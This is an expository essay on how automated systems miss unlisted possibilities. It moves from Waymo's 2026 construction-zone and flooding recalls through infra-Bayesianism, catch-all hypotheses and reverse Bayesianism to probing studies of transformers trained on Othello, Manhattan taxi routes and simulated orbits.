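A flooded road caused the next recall. On a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a temporary repair in which Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road, but did not change the cars' reasoning.

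The freeway failures are harder to interpret. In April 2026, Waymo recorded six cases of cars driving past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo left the field for describing the cause blank. A software update in June improved recognition of these zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

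The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled its software again, this time in all 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

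No public filing attributes these entries to a missing category. Waymo's software must already have had some way to represent a construction zone, or the June update could not have improved its recognition. That category may still have been too coarse to describe, for example, a closed lane with no cones across its entrance. Alternatively, the cars may have represented the closure correctly but ranked another hazard above it. The words "and/or" could mean that the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave it the wrong priority, or both, and the two failures need different fixes.

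A car can label every visible object correctly and still not consider that a person may be hidden behind one of them. Claims Journal reports a collision in which a Waymo car had been following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer. This may have been a failure of memory, like the lost tracking history in Tempe. In January 2026, another Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

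### What incident records can show

The Tempe investigators could describe part of the software's hypothesis space because they had the car's records, which gave the label and predicted path at each moment, and Uber's explanation of the rules that connected them. The records alone would have shown that the software was wrong about the woman, but not that it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

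Most recall filings describe the car's behaviour and include a short explanation by its maker, but the same behaviour can have several causes. The software may lack the right hypothesis or assign it a low probability. The sensors may be unable to distinguish it from another, or the software may identify the situation correctly but give it too low a priority. Engineers with access to the software could test some of these explanations by replaying the event with a clearer view. If the software then identified the situation correctly, it already had the category. A failure wouldn't prove that the category was missing, because no set of replays covers every possible input. In a system that learns its predictions from data, as Cruise's did when predicting pedestrians' paths, there may also be no written list of hypotheses to check.

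A good safety record cannot settle the matter either. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This is important evidence about the system's overall safety, because the total should already include any serious crashes caused by possibilities the software leaves out.

The figure is much weaker evidence about rare events. If a fleet has driven 270 million miles and a certain kind of event occurs on average once every 100 million miles, the lower of the two rates in Cruise's estimate, the fleet would meet it 2.7 times on average and have about a 7 per cent chance of never meeting it. If the event occurred once every billion miles, that chance would be about 76 per cent, so the record would probably not reveal a gap that only such an event could expose. A comparison of serious crashes also misses failures that hurt nobody,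 such as the entries into closed lanes in the autumn.

### Rare events in simulators

Engineers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. Learned simulators make this easier, because a model trained on recordings can generate new scenes without an engineer building each one by hand. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's version produces simulated camera images and laser readings, even for scenes its cars would almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

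A simulator can reveal a gap before anybody is hurt, but a person or a program has to choose the scene. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash and Cruise simulated its own collision, both after the event. Engineers who regard a situation as an "insane hypothetical" are unlikely to request it. Automatic variation could produce scenes that nobody requested, but only ones the simulator can represent. A model that has learned little about how a trapped person affects a car's movement might generate convincing images but get the wheel slip wrong.

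The designers also have to choose what counts as a failure. A test that counted only collisions would have given the Cruise car the same score whether it stayed still after hitting the woman or dragged her for 20 feet.

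## Reasoning methods that leave room for unlisted hypotheses

Engineers can simulate an elephant in the road only after somebody has thought of one. Some theorists have looked for ways to reason that help even with events nobody has thought of. Infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from about 2020, lets an agent describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Older methods from philosophy and economics reserve some probability for "none of the above" or give rules for revising an agent's beliefs once it has discovered a new possibility.

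### A rule for half the bits

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy used the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. Suppose the other bits follow no rule that the agent can represent. A person would soon notice the zeros and could bet on them without any theory of the rest.

An ordinary hypothesis is a probability distribution over whole sequences of bits, so it cannot predict the even bits without also assigning probabilities to the odd ones. Suppose the designer lists "every bit is 0", "even bits are 0 and odd bits are 1" and "every bit is a fair coin toss". Suppose also that every even bit so far has been 0, but the odd bits have included both a 0 and a 1. The odd bits rule out the first two hypotheses, although both predicted every even bit correctly. Only the coin-toss hypothesis remains, so the agent gives the next even bit a 50 per cent chance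 of being 0.

The designer could add a hypothesis with zeros in the even places and fair coin tosses in the odd ones. This would predict the even bits perfectly, but it would also commit the agent to probabilities for the odd bits, such as a more than 99 per cent chance of between 450 and 550 ones among the first 1,000. Spreading belief over many such hypotheses doesn't help, because an average of distributions is another distribution. Kosoy objects that an agent can only work with distributions that are fairly easy to compute, so it is certain from the start that the world is that simple.

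A large enough hypothesis space partly solves the problem. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of Solomonoff's prior learns to predict the even bits of a sequence when they are all 0, whatever the odd bits are. They left open whether it would also learn even bits that are 0 only 80 per cent of the time. The prior is also uncomputable.

### Sets of distributions

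In the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of distributions. For the bit sequence, the set contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits are fair coin tosses under some of these distributions, all 1 under others, and follow a pattern that no program can compute under others. The agent does not assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

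The set must be convex, meaning that if it contains distributions P and Q, it also contains every mixture wP + (1 − w)Q with w between 0 and 1. It must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any converging sequence of its members. For a single bit, the set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expected value of a payoff f under a set Ψ as the lowest expected value that any member μ gives it:

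E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent takes the action with the highest worst-case value, a rule known as maximin. Suppose somebody who may know the whole sequence sells the agent tickets that each pay a dollar if the prediction on them is correct. The table compares the agent's expected gain, in cents, when it believes the odd bits are fair coin tosses and when it makes no assumption about them.

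| Offer | Odd bits are fair tosses | Odd bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| "This even bit is 0", for 90 cents | +10 | +10 |
| "This odd bit is 1", for 45 cents | +5 | −45 |
| "This odd bit is 0", for 45 cents | +5 | −45 |
| Both odd-bit tickets, for 90 cents | +10 | +10 |
| No ticket | 0 | 0 |

An agent that believes the tosses are fair will buy any single ticket on an odd bit, so a seller who knows the sequence can offer it only losing tickets and take 45 cents each time. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses single tickets on odd bits but buys the pair, because one of the two is certain to pay. Ordinary expected values always add up, so an expected gain of 5 cents on each ticket makes 10 cents for the pair. Worst-case values need not add up, because no value of the bit makes both tickets lose.

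An agent will usually have several sets in its hypothesis space, with an ordinary prior over them. It values an action by taking the worst case in each set and averaging these, weighted by the prior. If the agent gives 95 per cent to the set with zeros in the even places and 5 per cent to a set that allows any value for every bit, the ticket on an even bit is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 cents, and the agent buys it. At 80 and 20 per cent, the ticket is worth −10 cents, and the agent declines it.

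### Updating without breaking a plan

An agent can abandon a good plan if it learns from an observation in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and then looking for the worst case again. Suppose an odd bit is already fixed but hidden, and somebody tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent gets a dollar if the bit is 1. On heads, it chooses between 40 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit is 0.

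Before the toss, planning to take the ticket is worth 50 cents on average whatever the bit is. Planning to take the cash is worth 70 cents if the bit is 1 but 20 cents if it is 0, so the agent plans to take the ticket. If the coin then lands heads, the ticket might pay nothing while the cash is certain, so an agent that forgets about tails takes the cash.

Appel and Kosoy's solution attaches two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe them as a scale λ and an offset b. After the toss, λ is the probability the distribution assigned to heads, and b is the part of the expected payoff that came from tails. An action's value under that distribution is λ times its expected payoff on heads, plus b. Here λ is 0.5, and b is 50 cents if the bit is 1 and nothing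 if it is 0. The ticket is again worth 50 cents either way, and the cash is worth 70 or 20 cents depending on the bit, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the values without changing their order. If a hypothesis contains only one distribution, the procedure gives the same answers as Bayes' rule.

### What the agent can count on

A partial description is true if the environment never does anything the description excludes. Several can be true at once. For example, "even bits are 0" and "anything can happen" are both true of the bit sequence. Each description has a maximin value, which is the best average reward an agent could guarantee if it knew only that description. If the agent can buy one ticket on an even bit per round, the maximin value is 10 cents for the first description and zero for the second.

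Appel and Kosoy show that a good learning algorithm will, in the long run, earn at least about as much per round as the highest of these values. The agent in the example will therefore eventually earn at least about 10 cents a round, even if an opponent chooses the odd bits in response to its earlier actions. The guarantee covers only hypothesis spaces that an agent can learn, which excludes those where one wrong first move could ruin it permanently.

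The seller with two prices could have used a partial description. Suppose one set in her hypothesis space gives average sales of 34 units at the low price and leaves sales at the high price open. Her worst-case revenue is then 68 at the low price and 0 at the high price, so she correctly charges the low price of 2. Caution alone would not keep her at that price if her space also included the description "at least 10 units at the high price", which would imply revenue of at least 100. To meet the guarantee, she would have to test the high price often enough to find that description false.

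Ann also benefits in matching pennies. If she leaves Ben's choices open, her best option is to toss her penny, which wins half the rounds on average whatever he does, provided he cannot foresee the toss. If her hypothesis space includes the true hypothesis that Ben shows heads at least 60 per cent of the time, she can count on winning about 60 per cent of the rounds. She does not need Ben's program in that space or an oracle that they share. Kosoy told AXRP that she expected guarantees for a wider range of games but had not yet proved them.

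### Results since 2024

Most of the proofs concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its own choice. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gave each option an unknown set of distributions and proved a limit on regret, defined as the maximin value times the number of rounds, T, minus what the agent earns. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with several steps per round and reduced the growth of regret in one such setting from T^(2/3) to √T. Ignoring constants, this lowers regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

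*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies predictors that may give several answers at once. For any hypothesis space, the best upper bound on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays constant or grows like √N or N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These results don't cover computation time, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is inefficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case that can be computed in reasonable time. In this case, options and outcomes are points inside balls, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations linking the chosen option to the average outcome. If there are too few equations to determine that average, the hypothesis leaves the rest of it unspecified.

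The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, and picks the option with the best worst case inside that region. If the results fall too far outside it, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. Kosoy and Pathak proved a regret bound of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later improved it to √T.

Small changes to this case, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast on all large examples. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy once the agent knows the right hypothesis, but learning which hypothesis is right remains hard.

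Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In their main test, one option gave a point 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70 per cent option also sometimes took away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign any probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability. The table shows results for agents that always took the option they currently rated best.

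| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, equal to the loss from choosing the worse option 99 times. The test is only indirect evidence about missing hypotheses, because the Bayesian agents' hypothesis spaces included both kinds of world, and the agent that failed had given risky worlds too little probability. The program also handles only small problems in which the state does not change.

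### Is it too cautious?

Another of Aryal and colleagues' examples shows more clearly why caution is a worry. One option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability can change every round. The agent always takes the second option, even if the first has paid more often over a long history. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an opponent could be making the first option look attractive, but it wastes money if there is no opponent.

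The reply is that the agent assumes the worst only about what its descriptions leave open, and that it considers the worst average outcome, not the worst conceivable one. Suppose an action gains 1 but could cause an accident that loses 1,000. Under a description that puts the chance of an accident at no more than 1 in 10,000, the action is still worth at least 0.9. And if a description allows the same disaster whatever the agent does, the disaster changes the value of every action by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice. So the possibility of a meteor need not stop the agent from acting. But the reply depends on the space containing descriptions that put useful limits on the dangers the agent's actions can affect.

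The guarantee can also be too weak. It concerns only total reward, so unexplained good luck can make up for bad decisions. Suppose the agent can count on 10 cents a round from the even bits, and the odd bits happen to bring it a gift of 50 cents a round. An agent that stopped buying tickets on the even bits would still earn five times what the guarantee requires. The theorem allows this, although a sensible algorithm would have no reason to stop. If the designer had thought to include a description such as "the odd bits bring at least 50 cents a round", the required total would have risen to 60 cents a round.

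The main limitation for a designer is that somebody still chooses the partial descriptions, and an agent without "even bits are 0" in its space gets no guarantee from that pattern. Appel and Kosoy reply that a partial description may be much easier to specify and learn than a complete one. It is also more likely to be true, because it excludes less.

They mention driverless cars as a possible application. In Tempe, a description that let any object near the road move in any direction at walking pace would have covered the woman's path, even if no available label or goal fitted her. But a car that applied it to everybody on the pavement would have to drive very slowly through most towns. A description that allows anything to happen is always true but useless for driving, so the designer has to find narrower ones that still cover unexpected movements. As with AIXI, the designer also still fixes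 the outcome space and the reward.

### None of the above

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should keep a catch-all hypothesis on their list, which is true if all the others are false. Suppose the coin agent gives 45 per cent each to a 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of heads, and 10 per cent to "something else". The coin lands heads. Bayes' rule now needs the probability of heads under "something else", which is an average over every unlisted hypothesis h:

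P(e | catch-all) = Σ P(e | h) × P(h | catch-all)

A catch-all hypothesis is the claim that every listed hypothesis is false. The probability of the evidence under it is a weighted sum over the unlisted hypotheses, and that sum is undefined because nobody has specified those hypotheses or their weights. Wesley Salmon objected in 1990 that finding this probability when assessing a scientific theory would require predicting the future history of science.

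The designer could make up a chance of heads for the catch-all, such as one half for each toss. The catch-all then behaves exactly like the hypothesis "0.5". If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.95, the catch-all is true, but the agent's belief in it falls towards zero because the hypothesis "0.6" fits the tosses better than "0.5" does.

Leaving out the number for the catch-all is more honest. The agent can still work out that seeing one head doubles the odds that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.3. But it can no longer work out how probable either hypothesis is, or what a bet on heads is worth. Infra-Bayesianism offers a way around this because it can represent the catch-all as the set of all probability distributions over toss sequences. A bet then has a definite worst-case value, though usually a low one.

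When scientists think of a new theory, they can take its starting probability from the catch-all's share. John Earman worried in 1992 that this would leave too little for later theories. If the catch-all starts with 10 per cent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth starts with about 0.01 per cent. A theory can still recover from such a low probability, as the coin hypothesis did from one in a million, but each new theory needs more evidence than the last.

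### When a new possibility turns up

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this moment in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. Learning of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where E and F are events the agent already knew about, π₀ gives its probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards.

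After seeing five heads in ten tosses, the coin agent gives 0.6 a probability of 66 per cent and 0.3 a probability of 34 per cent. Its designer then adds 0.5. If the new hypothesis gets 20 per cent, the others fall to 53 and 27 per cent, still about two to one. The rule does not determine the 20 per cent. If the agent had kept a record of its tosses, it could start again with three equally likely hypotheses and would reach 44.8 per cent for 0.5, 36.5 for 0.6 and 18.7 for 0.3. The ratio between the old hypotheses is the same, so here the rule agrees with a Bayesian who had the longer list from the start.

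Anna Mahtani published a counterexample in 2021. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also think "a tenant is singing" is as likely as "the landlord is singing". Then you realize there could be another tenant. If you keep both ratios, the landlord must be as likely as Bob alone and as likely as the two tenants combined. The other tenant's probability must then be zero, which rules out the new possibility as soon as you think of it.

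A defender can say that the rule applies to the old states, so "a tenant" must still mean Bob. That avoids the contradiction, but someone then has to decide which old descriptions to hold fixed, much as the diamond maximizer's designers had to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave a different kind of example, also in 2021. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You suspect an affair, which you think is four times as likely as an innocent friendship. Another friend points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. You had never considered this, and it makes the innocent friendship much more plausible relative to the affair, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at four to one.

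The result in this example does not depend on wording, because the new possibility explains the old evidence and supports one of the old hypotheses more than the other. *Unforeseen Evidence* accepts that becoming aware of something often provides information, but treats the discovery and the information as separate steps and applies ordinary updating only to the second. This preserves the rule but makes it less useful, because the agent has to work out how much of the change belongs to each step. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, instead model agents who can reason about their own lack of awareness, and do not require the old ratios to stay the same.

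Economists still use reverse Bayesianism. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies it to a contract designer who may not know all the types of people who could accept the contract. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe, which brings back something like the catch-all.

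Reverse Bayesianism helps only after somebody has discovered the missing possibility. The catch-all can record beforehand that the list may be incomplete, but it gives no forecast until somebody supplies a likelihood. It is most clearly useful after the discovery, as a source of probability for the new hypothesis. Of the three, only infra-Bayesianism gives the agent a way to choose actions while the possibility is still missing, and how well it protects the agent depends on which true partial descriptions are in the agent's hypothesis space.

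## Transformers trained on orbits, board games and taxi routes

Somebody still has to write an infra-Bayesian agent's partial descriptions, but nobody writes a list of hypotheses for a neural network. Engineers choose its architecture, a way of coding the data and a training task, and training then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well. The engineers' choices matter even for a large network that can imitate a great many rules. Many rules usually fit the same data, and the choices make the network more likely to learn some of them than others. This tendency is called the network's inductive bias.

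Researchers can study inductive bias by training a network on a world whose rules they already know. Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list called its outcome space, and gives each token on the list a probability of coming next. In practice every token gets at least a tiny probability, so training can make any of them more likely. But the transformer can never predict anything that isn't on the list. For example, a network whose tokens are eight compass directions and "end" cannot predict that a road will be closed.

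### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of the discs already on the board to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4, written in a vocabulary of 60 tokens. The network received no information about the rules, the colours or which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the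 four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, which the network could not have achieved by memorising games.

The researchers then tested whether the network's activations encoded the board, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from activations. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, while a probe with one more layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong.

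A probe that powerful might have computed the board itself, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to suit the new position, as expected if it used this board to make them. Across 1,000 positions from legal play, the new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the original predictions had been kept. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

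The linear probe had failed because of the categories the researchers chose. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found that a linear probe could recover the board state if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. These categories are convenient for predicting moves because one rule then covers both players.

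In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Every column is a legal move until it is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

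They therefore devised stricter tests and applied them to taxi routes in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, northeast, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from 91 million random walks.

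All three gave good directions. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the first found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The stricter tests gave a different picture:

- Compression: if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The scores were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 for the three networks, where 1 is perfect.
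- Distinction: if two routes lead to different places, the network should find the continuations that are possible from one and not the other. It found 20, 24 and almost 100 per cent of them.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

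This matters when a driver has to take a detour. To simulate detours, the researchers replaced the network's choice at some turns with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
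| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The same contrast appeared in Othello. A version of Othello-GPT trained on about 112,000 championship games failed at the first detour, while the version trained on random games continued almost perfectly. Expert games and efficient taxi routes cover only a small part of the possible games and routes.

### Looking inside the taxi network

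A network whose routes produce an impossible map may still contain an accurate one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly at least nine times in ten. When they changed the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination, the network usually chose the right move from there. They could also work out, for most streets, which intersection the street led to.

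The network failed because it sometimes misidentified the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, and when the pattern for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. These errors occurred mostly when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in training, but 5.4 per cent of those in the test that produced the impossible map.

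As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move. The share of routes with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The success rate under the harshest detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The network therefore made most of its illegal moves in the first test because it lost track of its position, but strengthening the pattern removed only about a quarter of the detour failures.

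In the first network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, only 13 per cent of intersections passed the same reading test. The network contained some information about the direction of the destination, but most of the map seems to be missing. Behaviour alone would not have distinguished the two cases, just as the recall filings for driverless cars could not show whether a category was missing or the software had failed to use it.

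The choice of architecture and training task also mattered. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did much better on the taxi task, while widening the layers helped very little. It also adds a second training task, in which the network predicts its own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, the one trained with this extra task represented 95 per cent of streets correctly and the other 82 per cent.

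### The inductive bias probe

A network may represent its world accurately and still not use that representation when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples without looking at its activations.

In the Othello version, the researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves and then have it label others. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. No single answer for an unseen board is correct, but a network that relies on the board should show two regularities, and the probe has a measure for each:

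R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A state here is a board. R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different boards, which should often get different labels. A network that labeled every game 1 would do perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

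The simplest test world was a short line of positions, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares to a frog jumping between lily pads. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had learned from the same kind of data and always predicted legal moves, so the transformer's lower scores were partly due to its architecture.

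The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart (D-IB). An identical transformer trained from scratch on the labels alone scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not improve the first score, and it lowered D-IB for all five architectures tested.

### Boards grouped by their legal moves

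The training task may explain this. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move doesn't need to distinguish them at that moment. Vafa and colleagues first tested this explanation by training networks to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The researchers then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. Every network treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike.

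This resembles Carey's example of a robot that recorded a better and a worse action under one label, but here no designer wrote the label. The network formed it because the training task rewarded telling some boards apart more than telling others apart.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced how this happens during training. They separated the squares that affect the next legal moves from those that don't, and identified three reasons training can improve the network's representation of a square. The representation may help predict the next move. It may also help predict later moves, because the network can reuse what it computed earlier. The third reason is that the network uses the same weights at every point in a game, so what it learns about a square when that square affects the next legal moves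 carries over to when it doesn't.

For squares that do not affect the next move, the first influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. The network therefore learns those squares too, but less well. This fits both the successful probes of Othello-GPT and the poor D-IB scores.

Grouping states by their legal moves can even be useful. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar activation patterns. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its position from the previous few turns. During training, the network first grouped intersections by their legal turns and later learned to tell them apart. So a network that groups states this way may still have an accurate map.

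### A network trained on orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that predicts orbits would move from the first kind of knowledge to the second.

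The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The data gave the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the sun and each planet at regular intervals. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They cut this range into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave each bin its own token. The network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

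The network did poorly on the inductive bias probe. In Newton's theory, the state of a solar system consists of the masses of its bodies and their relative positions and velocities. After further training on small datasets whose outputs depended only on this state, the network made similar predictions for some systems in very different states, and different predictions for some in nearly the same state.

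The researchers next trained it to predict the force itself. They supplied 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of simulated solar systems.

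| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, and three omit the distance. A simpler learner given the true state recovered the correct law from every sample, so the task was possible. The planets' tiny masses were not the cause either, since a new network that the researchers trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also yielded a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r).

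Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The results show that the network did not apply Newton's law, but they don't show that it learned five other laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so if the predicted forces were just inaccurate, it would probably find a different strange formula each time.

### Seven thousand unrelated bins

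Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the researchers had coded the positions as numbered bins. Each bin's token starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together, for example that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

The network had only partly learned the bins' positions. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its 768 numbers in the trained network, using a linear probe. The R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates, even after training on 20 billion tokens. The recovered positions were roughly right, but when the researchers plotted them around a circular orbit, they formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. Without accurate positions for two bodies, a network cannot calculate the distance between them, which it needs to calculate the force.

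They measured how the problem depends on the coding in smaller networks trained on a point moving back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the learned map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for it takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each token brought no further improvement. In larger networks, cutting 7,000 bins to 128 greatly improved the map, though bins that are too wide make the forecasts less precise.

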